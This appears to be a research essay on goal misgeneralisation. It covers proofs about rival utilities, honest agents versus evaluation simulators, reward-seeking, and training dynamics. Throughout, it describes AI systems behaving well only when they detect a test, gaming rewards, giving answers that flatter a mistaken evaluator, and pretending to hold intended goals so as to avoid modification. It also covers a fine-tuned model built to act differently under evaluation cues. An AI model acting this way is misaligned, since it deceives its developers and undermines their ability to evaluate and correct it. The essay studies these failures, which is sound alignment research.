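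Santos-Grueiro gives the example of an agent that has to cross a grid containing pools of lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails line the bridge. After deployment, the guardrails are missing half the time, and an agent that behaves well only when it sees them may walk into the lava. This might be because it wrongly believes that there is no lava where there are no guardrails, or because it has a different goal and uses the guardrails to recognise a test. Nothing it does during the tests reveals which explanation is right, although the two require quite different remedies.

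Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much the agent's behaviour can change. Let $\mathbf{R}$ record whether the agent is in a test or in deployment, with equal probability, and let $Z$ now stand for everything the agent observes. The mutual information $I(Z;\mathbf{R})$ measures how much its observations reveal about which of the two it is in. The total variation distance between its actions in tests and in deployment, which is the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions, then satisfies

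$$V \le \sqrt{2\,I(Z;\mathbf{R})}.$$

If an agent's observations reveal only 0.005 nats (about 0.007 bits) about whether it is being tested or deployed, no action can be more than 10 percentage points more likely in deployment than in tests. Developers can therefore limit the difference by making tests realistic. But the limit applies to average behaviour. Suppose a cue never appears in tests but appears in one in every 1,000 deployed cases. The cue reveals almost nothing on average, yet the agent could do something disastrous every time the cue appears. Once the observations reveal more than half a nat, the formula no longer limits how differently the agent can behave.

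Santos-Grueiro shows that such an agent is easy to build. After ordinary fine-tuning, a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, complied perfectly when the prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation and behaved differently when the same intention was only implicit. The experiment does not show how often such models arise by accident.

Santos-Grueiro argues that evaluators need evidence beyond an agent's inputs and outputs, such as its internal representations, to tell whether it behaves well everywhere or only in tests. Researchers still don't know how to show that a particular internal feature corresponds to a goal the agent would keep outside the tests.

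## Why capability in training does not settle the utility

When two utilities have the same optimal policies on every training distribution, we can't tell from perfect performance in training which of them an agent has learned. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, so an agent whose goal is to reach the coin would score as well as one whose goal is to reach the right-hand end. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, their trained agents usually ran past it.

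In a smaller version of the game, the coin lies either at the end of the level or on a ledge halfway along. The agent can see the coin, but it has time to reach only one of the two places. The objective utility $U$ is 1 if the agent gets the coin and 0 otherwise. A rival utility $\tilde{U}$ is 1 if the agent reaches the end and 0 otherwise. When the coin is at the end, going there maximises both utilities. When the coin is on the ledge, an agent that maximises $\tilde{U}$ still goes to the end and scores 0 under $U$.

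### Capable everywhere, or capable in training

Suppose first that an agent is optimal for $U$ under every shift. It then gets the coin wherever the coin lies, so its internal utility can't be $\tilde{U}$. This follows almost by definition, because an internal utility has to fit the agent's behaviour outside training too. The agent may still prefer some policies that are optimal for $U$ over others, such as those that take the quickest route to the coin.

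Now suppose only that the agent is optimal for $U$ on the training distributions, which is usually all that developers can check. In the game, the agent then goes to the end of the level when the coin is there, which fits both $U$ and $\tilde{U}$. Bellot and colleagues expect an agent's internal utility to be correlated with the measured one, since pursuing it has to earn good scores in training. In the coin game, the two utilities agree perfectly in training but lead to opposite choices when the coin is on the ledge.

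### Lemma 1

Friedl and colleagues turn this observation into a general result. Their *training strategy* has three parts: an objective utility $U$ that depends only on what the developers can observe, a procedure for collecting data from a set $\mathcal{S}$ of training distributions, and an algorithm that trains an initial agent on that data. A game with many moves fits this scheme because, as Richens and Everitt note, we can treat the choice of a whole policy as a single decision.

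Write $\Pi^*_U(\sigma)$ for the set of policies that are optimal for $U$ under the shift $\sigma$. The lemma uses three definitions:

- *Goal-environment ambiguity*: the training environment is ambiguous between $U$ and $\tilde{U}$ if $\Pi^*_U(\sigma) = \Pi^*_{\tilde{U}}(\sigma)$ for every $\sigma$ in $\mathcal{S}$.
- *Substantial divergence*: $\tilde{U}$ substantially diverges from $U$ if there is some shift under which every policy that is optimal for $\tilde{U}$ is very suboptimal for $U$.
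- *Goal misgeneralisation*: an agent misgeneralises on some new distributions if it is robustly capable by $U$ on all of $\mathcal{S}$, and on the new distributions it is robustly capable by some other $\tilde{U}$ while its policies are very suboptimal for $U$.

Friedl and colleagues don't put a number on "very suboptimal". The word "every" makes the second definition fairly strict. If the agent had time to visit both the ledge and the end, it could maximise $\tilde{U}$ and pick up the coin on the way, so $\tilde{U}$ would not count as substantially divergent, even though an agent that wanted only to reach the end might ignore the coin. In CoinRun itself, touching the coin ends the level, which gives such an agent a reason to avoid it.

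Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define the failure slightly differently. They require that the agent could also achieve the intended goal in the new setting with a little further training or a better prompt. If an agent has never learned to recognise a coin away from the wall, and would need to learn this almost from scratch, Shah and colleagues would attribute its failure to a lack of capability, but Friedl and colleagues would call it goal misgeneralisation, provided that the agent competently reaches the end of the level.

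Lemma 1 concerns a training strategy that may output any agent robustly capable on $\mathcal{S}$, as measured by the objective utility. If the training environment is ambiguous between $U$ and a substantially divergent $\tilde{U}$, the strategy may output an agent that misgeneralises on distributions outside $\mathcal{S}$ because it optimises $\tilde{U}$ there.

The proof constructs such an agent:

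1. Take an agent that outputs an optimal policy for $\tilde{U}$ under every shift, and give it a correct model of the environment. In the game, this agent knows where the coin is and always goes to the end.
2. On every training distribution, its policy is optimal for $\tilde{U}$. By ambiguity, the same policy is optimal for $U$. While the coin lies at the end, the agent always gets it.
3. The agent is therefore robustly capable on $\mathcal{S}$ by the objective utility, so it is among the agents that the training strategy may output.
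4. By substantial divergence, there is a shift $\tilde{\sigma}$ under which all policies that are optimal for $\tilde{U}$ are very suboptimal for $U$. This shift lies outside $\mathcal{S}$, because step 2 showed that the agent's policies are optimal for $U$ everywhere inside it. In the game, $\tilde{\sigma}$ puts the coin on the ledge.
5. Under $\tilde{\sigma}$, the agent is still optimal for $\tilde{U}$ and very suboptimal for $U$. It therefore misgeneralises.

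### Accurate beliefs and a rival utility

The agent in the proof has no false beliefs. A planner can use an accurate causal model to maximize any utility over the model's variables, so we can build this agent by giving a planner the true model of the game and $\tilde{U}$. If we give the same planner $U$ instead, it goes to the ledge. Both agents know which choice would get the coin.

However, competence at $\tilde{U}$ requires an accurate model only of the variables that affect $\tilde{U}$. If obstacles sometimes block the usual route, an agent that reaches the end under every shift must have an accurate model of the obstacles. It may have no model of coins, which don't affect $\tilde{U}$. So when training doesn't determine an agent's utility, it also doesn't determine which parts of the environment the agent has to model.

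### What the proof relies on

The definition of ambiguity asks for more than the proof uses. Step 2 needs every policy that is optimal for $\tilde{U}$ to be optimal for $U$ as well, but it doesn't need the converse:

$$\Pi^*_{\tilde{U}}(\sigma) \subseteq \Pi^*_U(\sigma) \quad \text{for every } \sigma \text{ in } \mathcal{S}.$$

Suppose an agent wants to reach the end of the level as fast as possible. A slow route to the coin is optimal for $U$ but not for this agent, so the two utilities have different optimal policies and the environment is not ambiguous between them. But whatever this agent does in training is optimal for $U$, and it still ignores a coin on the ledge. The lemma therefore extends to rival utilities with extra preferences that $U$ doesn't measure. If instead some of a rival's optimal policies are bad for $U$, an agent with that rival utility may choose one of them in training,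 and training can then correct it.

The proof also relies on a gap in the training distributions. If $\mathcal{S}$ contained every possible shift, no utility could have the same optimal policies as $U$ throughout $\mathcal{S}$ and also diverge from it somewhere. Closing part of the gap rules out some rival utilities. For example, if the developers put the coin on the ledge in 1 per cent of training levels, an agent that always goes to the end has a regret of 0.01 and is no longer optimal.

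But real training rarely drives regret to zero. If training may output any agent with a regret of at most 0.01, the agent that always goes to the end is again a possible output, and we can repeat the proof with "regret of at most 0.01" in place of "optimal". Similarly, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training only approximately maximises expected value.

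The last condition is that the training strategy may output any capable agent. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy *indifferent* between two agents if, for all the developers know, its algorithm may output either. They note that a strategy that keeps training until the agent reaches some level of capability is not indifferent between an agent above that level and one below it. But two agents that are both optimal in training are above any such level.

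The condition describes what the developers can't rule out, so the conclusion does too. "May output" means that they can't rule the outcome out, and doesn't give its probability. The lemma is compatible with training that produces the coin-seeking agent 999 times out of 1,000, and with training that never does. Infinitely many utilities agree with $U$ in training, but we can't get a probability by counting them unless we know how the algorithm selects among them.

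### Whether the lemma is trivial

One could object that the lemma assumes nearly all of its conclusion. It supposes that training may output any agent that is perfect in training, describes one such agent with a bad utility, and concludes that training may output that agent. Real training algorithms also favour some of these agents over others. Shah and colleagues consider two settings of a network's parameters that both do well in training but differ in testing. They write that the outcome depends on random effects, such as the initial parameters, and on *inductive biases*, the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to favour some solutions over others. Langosco and colleagues likewise treat the existence of a rival goal as necessary for goal misgeneralisation but far from sufficient, and expect the outcome to depend mostly on inductive biases. *Understanding Goal Generalisation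 in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies over 100 training pipelines to predict an agent's behaviour in new environments from how it was trained, which would be hopeless if the outcome of training were random.

A small experiment illustrates how something other than the reward can determine a model's behaviour. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to judge whether a user had solved an addition problem correctly. Rejecting a wrong answer earned the model 1 point. Accepting one earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the simulated evaluator was. If all these levels were equally likely, accepting a wrong answer earned the same on average as rejecting it. The rate at which the model wrongly agreed with the user was 47.4 per cent before training and 47.9 per cent after training without any information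 about the evaluator. The reward favoured neither response on average, and the model largely kept its original habit.

The objection is right about the proof, which is short, and that training is biased toward some goals. But a bias helps developers only if they know what it is and it favours the goal they want. In Harris and colleagues' experiment, the starting habit was the bad one. An algorithm can also be strongly biased and still be indifferent in Friedl and colleagues' sense, if the developers don't know which agent it is biased toward.

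The lemma limits what could guarantee that an agent has learned the objective utility. A developer who offers only the agent's scores on $\mathcal{S}$ as evidence has not excluded any rival utility that fits those scores, and making the agent more capable on the same distributions would not help. To exclude such rivals, the developer needs wider training distributions, a reason to think that no harmful rival exists, or a fact about which utilities the training algorithm tends to produce.

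### Testing on unseen requirements

There is also a positive result that doesn't depend on which solutions training tends to produce. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes that developers write down many separate requirements instead of a single score. Each requirement consists of a loss function $\ell$, a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of cases and a maximum acceptable average loss $\tau$. For a self-driving car, one requirement might limit how far it departs from ordinary human driving on open roads, and another might limit its collisions in a set of dangerous situations. Better driving on open roads can't make up for failing the second requirement, even if the dangerous situations are rare in normal traffic.

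Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the requirements come from some population $\mathcal{T}$. The developers train on a sample of them and then draw a fresh sample to test the finished system $h$. If $r_t(h)$ is the system's average loss on requirement $t$, its risk over the population is

$$R(h;\mathcal{T}) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\Big[\max\{r_t(h)-\tau_t,\,0\}^2\Big].$$

The quantity of interest is the gap between this risk and the same average over the training requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that developers can estimate the gap to within $\epsilon$, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, by testing

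$$N = \left\lceil \frac{8\log(4/\delta)}{\epsilon^2} \right\rceil$$

fresh requirements with $\lceil 1/\epsilon \rceil$ cases each, and checking the same number of training requirements in the same way. For an error of 0.1 and a confidence of 95 per cent, this comes to 3,506 fresh requirements and 70,120 cases in all. The proof makes no assumption about how training chose the system, so the result holds even if training was indifferent.

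Lemma 1 concerns shifts outside $\mathcal{S}$, and here the developers can sample the requirements the system will face later. Suppose that a fifth of the requirements in the population put the coin on the ledge, but the training sample contained none of these. Suppose also that the loss for missing the coin is 1 and the threshold is 0. An agent that always goes to the end then has a gap of 0.2, which the test would very probably reveal. If only 1 per cent of the requirements put the coin on the ledge, the gap is 0.01, well within the margin of error. If the population contains no such requirements, sampling will not expose the agent, however large the sample. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to choose requirements that capture what people want.

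### Honest answers and true answers

Friedl and colleagues prove Lemma 1 as a step towards a result about honesty. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the underlying problem. It describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that looks for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of these actions might tamper with the cameras, so that the pictures look fine whatever is happening. The model may have information about the tampering that the pictures don't show, and the developers want the model to report it.

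Harris and colleagues describe the two kinds of reporter that Christiano and colleagues contrast. A "direct translator" reports what the model represents, and a "human simulator" reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence. Friedl and colleagues call the second kind an *evaluation simulator*, because the evaluator does not have to be human.

Suppose someone asks an agent about a variable $Y$. The agent's answer $D$ is *truthful* if $D = Y$. It is *honest* if it is the value that the agent considers most likely, given its observations $\mathbf{pa}_D$ and its own model $\mathcal{M}^A$:

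$$D \in \arg\max_y \Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = y \mid \mathbf{pa}_D).$$

A football referee who relies on linesmen is honest when repeating their report, but will still make some wrong calls if they are right 99 per cent of the time.

Honesty and truthfulness coincide for agents that are capable enough and see enough. Friedl and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 assumes that, whatever the agent observes, one value of $Y is the most likely and is almost always the true one. Below some level of regret, the agent's best guesses are then always correct, so its honest policies are exactly its truthful ones. By Richens and Everitt's theorem, an agent with low enough regret has a model close to the true one. The true model gives the right answer a probability of 1, so a model that is off by 0.1 gives it at least 0.9. The right answer remains the agent's best guess as long as the error is below one half.

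The assumption about what the agent sees is demanding. Friedl and colleagues prove that it holds only if the agent's observations determine the answer with certainty. The weather reporter that has to say whether the sun was shining does not meet this condition unless temperature, rainfall and wind speed always determine whether it was.

If the developers can check an answer, they can reward the agent for getting it right. An agent that wants the reward then expects to do best by stating its best guess, even if that guess rests on mistaken beliefs. Economists have long used similar incentives, as in sealed-bid auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid, so that bidders do best to bid what the item is worth to them. But the auction gives bidders this incentive only because the auctioneer hands over the item each time. The developers also want honest answers after training, when no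 reward follows, and to questions whose answers they can't check. They therefore need training to give the agent a utility that favours honesty in these cases too.

### When the evaluator makes mistakes

Suppose developers train an AI system to classify code as correct or incorrect, and an engineer marks its answers. The system scores 1 if its answer $D$ agrees with the engineer's opinion $E$, and 0 otherwise.

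If the engineer errs at random on 10 per cent of the code, the system can't predict the errors. Calling faulty code faulty scores 0.9 on average and calling it correct scores 0.1, so the honest answer still scores higher. But if the engineer always overlooks one type of fault, the honest answer scores 0 on code with that fault and the false one scores 1.

Friedl and colleagues call the second kind of mistake *learnable*. An evaluator makes learnable mistakes if, on some training distribution, the most likely verdict given what the agent sees differs from the most likely truth:

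$$\arg\max_y \Pr(E = y \mid \mathbf{pa}_D) \ne \arg\max_y \Pr(Y = y \mid \mathbf{pa}_D).$$

Their Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is a dishonest evaluation simulator. This result does not require ambiguity or indifference. The agent is optimal for the engineer's verdicts, so when the engineer is mistaken, it gives the answer the engineer would mark correct, even though its accurate model leads it to believe a different one.

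The agent's model only has to be accurate about what affects its score. If the fault doesn't affect anything the engineer sees, an agent can predict the engineer's verdicts perfectly without knowing that the fault exists, so its false answer might not be dishonest.

Trained systems don't always fit their evaluators so closely. Harris and colleagues cite experiments in which a stronger language model, trained on a weaker model's answers, avoided some of the weaker model's errors without seeing the true answers, but reproduced others. They suggest that training tends to smooth over errors that are complicated to fit, while a simple systematic error, such as rewarding agreement with the user, is easy to fit. This doesn't contradict Theorem 5.1, which covers only optimal models. A model that corrects its evaluator's predictable errors doesn't get the best possible score from that evaluator. When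 the training score is wrong, a system that scores below the maximum may be closer to what its developers want.

Theorem 5.2 deals with a better evaluator. Suppose that the developers train only on code simple enough for the engineer to judge perfectly. After training, the system meets code with subtle faults that the engineer can't detect. Two utilities fit the training equally well:

$$U_{\text{truth}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D = Y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad U_{\text{verdict}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D = E \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

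The truth and the verdict differ on the subtle faults but are always the same in training, so the environment is ambiguous between the two utilities. A training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may therefore output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent, even though every mark it gave in training was correct. Friedl and colleagues say in their abstract that no strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. This omits the condition of indifference and makes the theorem sound stronger than it is.

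### Which agent matches the objective utility

In Lemma 1, Friedl and colleagues write $U$ for the training utility and $\tilde{U}$ for the rival. In the proof of Theorem 5.2, they write $U$ for the utility that rewards the true answer and $\tilde{U}$ for the one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. But the theorem assumes that the developers train on the evaluator's verdict, so by the convention of Lemma 1 the two symbols should be swapped.

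The theorem still holds when the letters change, because ambiguity between two utilities holds in both directions. We don't need Lemma 1 to see that training may output the evaluation simulator, since this agent is optimal for the training utility everywhere. The letters obscure the fact that the honest agent is the one whose utility differs from the training utility. The evaluation simulator's internal utility matches the objective utility exactly. Under Friedl and colleagues' definition, the honest agent misgeneralises if the engineer is wrong often enough, because it scores perfectly in training and then competently pursues something that the training utility doesn't reward.

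Suppose that after training, 10 per cent of the code has faults that the engineer can't see, and that the engineer judges the rest correctly.

| Agent | Average score in training | Later score by the engineer's verdict | Later score by the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation simulator | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Honest agent | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

Matching the objective utility is therefore different from matching the intended goal. In the coin game the two coincide, because the program rewards the agent for getting the coin wherever it lies, which is also what the developers want. With the code checker, the developers want true answers but can reward only answers that look true to the engineer, so they should hope that the agent's utility differs from the objective utility. In the terms of Hubinger and colleagues, the evaluation simulator has perfect inner alignment, and the failure is in outer alignment.

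In training, every correct answer scored 1 and every false answer scored 0, so the scores fit the truth as well as they fit the engineer's verdict. Because they exist only for the training cases, we can't tell from them alone which of the two is the objective utility. But we can ask how the developers' procedure would have scored a new case if it had come up in training. The engineer would have marked code with a hidden fault as correct, and the system would have earned a point for agreeing, so by this test the objective utility is the verdict.

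The difference affects what happens when developers widen the training distributions. In the coin game, adding levels with the coin on the ledge makes going to the end suboptimal and favours agents that want the coin. For the code checker, harder cases favour honesty only if the evaluator can judge them correctly. If developers add code with hidden faults and the same engineer marks it, the ambiguity also disappears, but now the honest agent loses points and the evaluation simulator does not. The engineer's mistakes are now a learnable part of the training, so by Theorem 5.1 every agent that is optimal for the new scores simulates the engineer.

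## Why training might favour a different utility

When two utilities earn the same score in training, other factors determine which one the agent acquires. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, divide the influences on an agent's motivations into fitness and prior. A motivation's *fitness* is how much training strengthens it because of the behaviour it produces. Its *prior* covers everything else that makes a network more or less likely to have it, such as what the network learned before reinforcement learning. They compare combining the two to Bayesian inference, and expect the agent's motivation to be something like a draw from the resulting distribution, so it may not be the fittest one.

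They use "motivation" to mean a tendency to choose actions that the system believes will lead to some result. Like an internal utility, a motivation is a way to predict behaviour, without any assumption about the mechanisms that produce it. But one system may have several motivations, each active in different situations.

Their example is a coding agent whose reward for each task is the number of tests its program passes plus a rating from a second network. Some of the tests are wrong. An agent that wants only to write correct programs fails those tests, so it is less fit than one that wants to pass every test. A flawed reward therefore puts the intended goal at a disadvantage. If the reward has no flaws, the intended goal is as fit as any rival, and which one training favours depends on the prior.

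Researchers have proposed several reasons why the outcome might differ from the objective utility.

### Simple goals and early goals

Networks tend to learn simple policies before complex ones, and a proxy is often simpler than the objective it tracks. An agent can run to the right-hand end of a CoinRun level without recognising coins. Once a policy earns the maximum reward, changing it can't increase the reward. An agent may therefore learn the proxy first and keep it.

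In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) studied how policies develop during training by teaching an agent to take the shortest path to a piece of cheese in a small grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes, and equally likely to be anywhere in the grid in the others. At first the agent moved up or left at random. Later it headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could. It walked straight to the cheese only in the third phase. At each change, regret fell sharply and the policy became more complex.

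Their theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner. After $n$ episodes, how strongly this learner favours a region of similar policies depends on the region's average regret $G$ and complexity $\lambda$. Leaving out smaller terms, it favours the region with the lowest value of

$$F \approx nG + \lambda \log n.$$

The number $\lambda$, the *local learning coefficient*, is smaller when more of the nearby parameter settings do almost equally well. If the proxy has regret $G_1$ and complexity $\lambda_1$, and the true objective has a lower regret $G_2$ and a higher complexity $\lambda_2$, the learner abandons the proxy when

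$$n(G_1 - G_2) > (\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)\log n.$$

Suppose that 1 per cent of training levels put the coin on the ledge, so that an agent that always runs to the end has a regret of 0.01. Suppose that going for the coin is 10 units more complex than running to the end. The learner then switches to the coin after about 9,100 episodes. If no training level puts the coin on the ledge, the left side is zero and the learner never switches. More training of the same kind strengthens its preference for the proxy, because $\log n$ keeps growing.

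The obvious objection to this argument is that the agent in the cheese experiment eventually gave up its proxy. Under this theory, an early, simple goal survives only if it loses the agent no reward in training, or so little that training ends before the agent switches goals. The argument still applies to every case of goal-environment ambiguity. Simplicity also doesn't always favour the wrong goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, which tested agents in over 250 new environments, found that salient features drive generalisation, and sometimes the salient feature is the one developers care about.

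Unlike the idealised learner, real training may also depend on the order of events. Mallen and Shlegeris describe an agent that tries a trick early in training and gets caught a few times. It may never try a subtler version, even if that would have earned more reward. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out more generally that the reward function evaluates only the behaviour that training explores. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a study of how a model's starting point affects reinforcement learning, describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

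This path dependence can preserve good habits as well as bad ones. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish reinforcement learning without learning to cheat, even though cheating would have been rewarded, because they never tried it. If so, a model's goals depend heavily on what it learned before reinforcement learning, and we can't predict them from the reward function alone.

### Means that become goals

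Some things, such as knowledge, power and resources, help with almost any task. *What goals will AIs have?*, a list of hypotheses about future systems, treats a drive towards them as a special case of a proxy goal. For example, suppose an errand robot does better on most tasks with a full battery. Training strengthens its tendency to charge whether it wants a full battery for its own sake or only to finish its errands. A standing drive to charge also saves the robot from working out each time whether it needs to, so it may come to pursue charge as a goal in itself.

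But a robot that charges when it should be delivering a parcel loses points, and training will correct it. Mallen and Shlegeris similarly say that drives of this kind aren't maximally fit on their own and have to combine with other motivations. The drive could still survive as one motivation among several, with a weight that suits the training tasks. That weight might be quite wrong elsewhere, for instance if the robot became able to take power from other machines. Training would not have corrected the weight for that situation, because the robot never encountered it.

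The same process could turn another kind of agent into a reward-seeker. Suppose an agent pursues high reward only as a means to some further goal. If reward is the right means in every training episode, the agent never has to use the part of its reasoning that refers to the further goal. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that this part might wither, leaving an agent that wants reward for its own sake. This depends on training removing machinery that the agent doesn't use.

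### Strategies that work in every environment

A system trained in many environments can learn a separate habit for each or a single strategy for all of them. Training in any environment strengthens the shared strategy, but it strengthens only the habit specific to that environment. More varied training should therefore favour strategies that work everywhere. Reward-seeking is one candidate, since every training environment has a score.

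Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives examples of each without the other. A game-playing agent hacked its reward by spinning its boat in circles to collect points, but it wasn't seeking reward because it had no concept of one. A coding model that seeks reward might notice that it could cheat on its tests, but write the program properly because it reasons that a grader would probably catch it.

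A short calculation shows how variety could matter. Let $p$ be the probability that an agent reasons about its reward on a given attempt. Let $r_S$ be its average reward when it does and $r_L$ its average reward when it relies on local habits. Its expected reward is $p\,r_S + (1-p)\,r_L$. If training follows the gradient of this quantity by adjusting $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, then

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p)(r_S - r_L).$$

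Reward-seeking spreads only while it earns more reward than the habits do. It spreads slowly while it is rare, because the agent seldom tries it.

*Physics of RL* (2026) explores a toy model with similar dynamics, in which local habits and the skill of reasoning about reward both improve with practice, and lessons from one environment partly transfer to others. With only one environment, good habits can catch up before a rare strategy has spread. By the equation above, $1/p$ falls by about $r_S - r_L$ per unit of training when $p$ is small. If an agent starts by reasoning about reward in one attempt in 1,000, and its habits catch up once $1/p$ has fallen by 20, it will by then be reasoning about reward in only one attempt in 980.

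Now suppose the agent trains in $n$ environments at once, and training in each one has a tenth as much effect on reward-seeking in each of the others, while the habits don't transfer. The fall in $1/p$ becomes $20\,(1 + 0.1(n-1))$. With about 500 environments this reaches 1,000, and reward-seeking takes over. If reward-seeking starts ten times rarer, it needs about ten times as many environments. Similarly, in the simulations in *Physics of RL*, the variety needed for reward-seeking to dominate rises as its initial probability falls, along a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes.

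Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) aims to replace such toy models with *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework that researchers can apply to real training. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, so that researchers can measure and test claims that they have mostly argued about in words. Van der Weij and colleagues verified the framework empirically across several training pipelines.

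In the toy example, training in more environments can favour a shared strategy over local habits even when the total amount of training is fixed. If developers spread the training evenly over 500 environments, each local habit gets 0.2 per cent of it. A shared strategy that also receives a tenth of the effect of training in each of the other environments gets the equivalent of about 10 per cent.

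These results depend on reward-seeking giving the agent some advantage. In *Physics of RL*, it has to bring more skill on average than the local habits and transfer at least as well. One commenter on the post objected that reward-seeking might depend on local skill, since an agent that knows what a grader rewards still has to know how to write the program. In that case, reward-seeking would bring no advantage and wouldn't spread. The model also assumes that learning local habits doesn't help the agent learn reward-seeking, or vice versa, which its author considers unrealistic.

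Varied training also favours anything else that works in every environment, such as arithmetic or following instructions. If the reward matches the instructions in every environment, an agent that follows instructions scores as well as one that seeks reward. Reward-seeking gains an advantage where the two differ, as with the coding agent's wrong tests. So variety is most worrying when rewards are flawed, and developers who add new environments usually add new flaws.

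### Whether agents want reward at all

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) challenges the assumption that reinforcement learning naturally produces agents that want reward. In most algorithms, the reward is a number that determines how far to adjust the network. The adjustment strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded actions, which need not involve any thought of reward. For example, a cleaning robot might have a circuit that makes it reach for trash in the middle of its view. Rewarding the robot for collecting trash strengthens this circuit, even if the robot has no concept of reward. Turner argues that training produces a collection of such context-dependent tendencies.

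Turner also argues that an agent with goals of its own may have a reason to avoid reward. For example, a robot that cares about clean rooms could foresee that pressing its own reward button would train it to care about the button. It would then clean less, so given its present goals, it shouldn't press the button.

The equation for $p$ partly supports Turner. If an agent never thinks about reward, $p$ is zero and stays there, however much reward the agent would have received by seeking it. This may well be true of a game-playing network that has never encountered the concept. But language models learned from text that includes a lot about reinforcement learning, graders and tests, so they can think about reward before training gives them any reason to. *Physics of RL* cites cases in which such reasoning emerged without anyone trying to produce it, although vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make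 Olmo a reward seeker?*, found no measurable shift towards it in another model.

Turner is right that we can't infer an agent's goal from the fact that a reward trained it. But this argument doesn't rule out reward-seeking or show that the agent's collection of tendencies will amount to the intended goal. Mallen and Shlegeris treat such a collection as one of several outcomes that can get the highest reward in training. They expect it to do worse than a general motivation whenever training presents a new kind of task, because the agent has no suitable tendency yet but may already know what would score well.

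### Agents that understand their training

Suppose an agent understands that it is in training, and that its behaviour now affects what it will become or whether anyone will deploy it. Suppose also that it has a goal it hopes to pursue later. A high score then serves almost any such goal, because a low score might lead the developers to change or discard the agent. Agents with very different goals will therefore all score well, so we can learn little from the score about which goal an agent has.

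Bayes' rule makes the loss of evidence precise. For two possible goals $g_1$ and $g_2$,

$$\frac{\Pr(g_1 \mid \text{high score})}{\Pr(g_2 \mid \text{high score})} = \frac{\Pr(\text{high score} \mid g_1)}{\Pr(\text{high score} \mid g_2)} \times \frac{\Pr(g_1)}{\Pr(g_2)}.$$

Suppose the intended goal and a rival goal start out equally likely, and an agent with the intended goal scores well with probability 0.95. If an agent with the rival goal doesn't understand its training, it might score well with probability 0.2, so a high score raises the probability of the intended goal from 50 to 83 per cent. If an agent with the rival goal does understand its training, it also scores well with probability 0.95, so a high score leaves the probability of the intended goal at 50 per cent.

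Developers can often remove goal-environment ambiguity by adding the right cases to training. But an agent that understands its training can give the approved answer in the added cases too, if it recognises them as training.

The argument requires an agent with a goal that extends beyond the current episode, because an agent that only wants to finish its current task gains nothing by protecting its future self. The agent must also acquire this goal before training has settled its behaviour, and by then it may already have the intended one. Finally, Mallen and Shlegeris note that an agent that pretends to have the intended goal spends effort on reasoning that a simpler agent could skip, and that it may mistake a test for a real opportunity and reveal its actual goal.

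At least part of the required reasoning already occurs. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about how its actions will shape future models. They hadn't tried to elicit this, and the environments didn't mention training. The model sometimes reasoned that a bad action now might make similar actions more likely later, and took this into account when choosing what to do.

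In these examples, GLM-5.3 appeared to think it was protecting the goals its developers wanted, but a model could protect bad goals by the same kind of reasoning. Once an agent understands training, that understanding tends to preserve whatever goal the agent already has. It doesn't in itself push the agent towards a bad goal, but it makes the goals a model acquires early more important.

### Training that stops short of the best score

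Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that no trained system fully satisfies its objective, even if the developers specify it perfectly. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the average loss over all the cases that the system might meet. They compare the system that training actually produces, $\hat f$, with three others: $\tilde f$, the network of the same design that does best on the training data; $f_\Theta$, the network of that design that does best on all cases; and $f^*$, the best system of any design. The total shortfall is then

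$$\mathcal{L}(\hat f) - \mathcal{L}(f^*) = \underbrace{\mathcal{L}(\hat f) - \mathcal{L}(\tilde f)}_{\text{optimisation}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{L}(\tilde f) - \mathcal{L}(f_\Theta)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{L}(f_\Theta) - \mathcal{L}(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}}.$$

Developers have limited time to search for the best parameters, limited data, and networks of limited size. Maier and colleagues conclude that, in practice, each of these limits always causes some error.

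They describe all three as nonnegative, but the optimisation error can be negative. Developers often stop training early because the network can then do better on new cases than one that fits the training data perfectly. The conclusion that some shortfall almost always remains is still surely correct.

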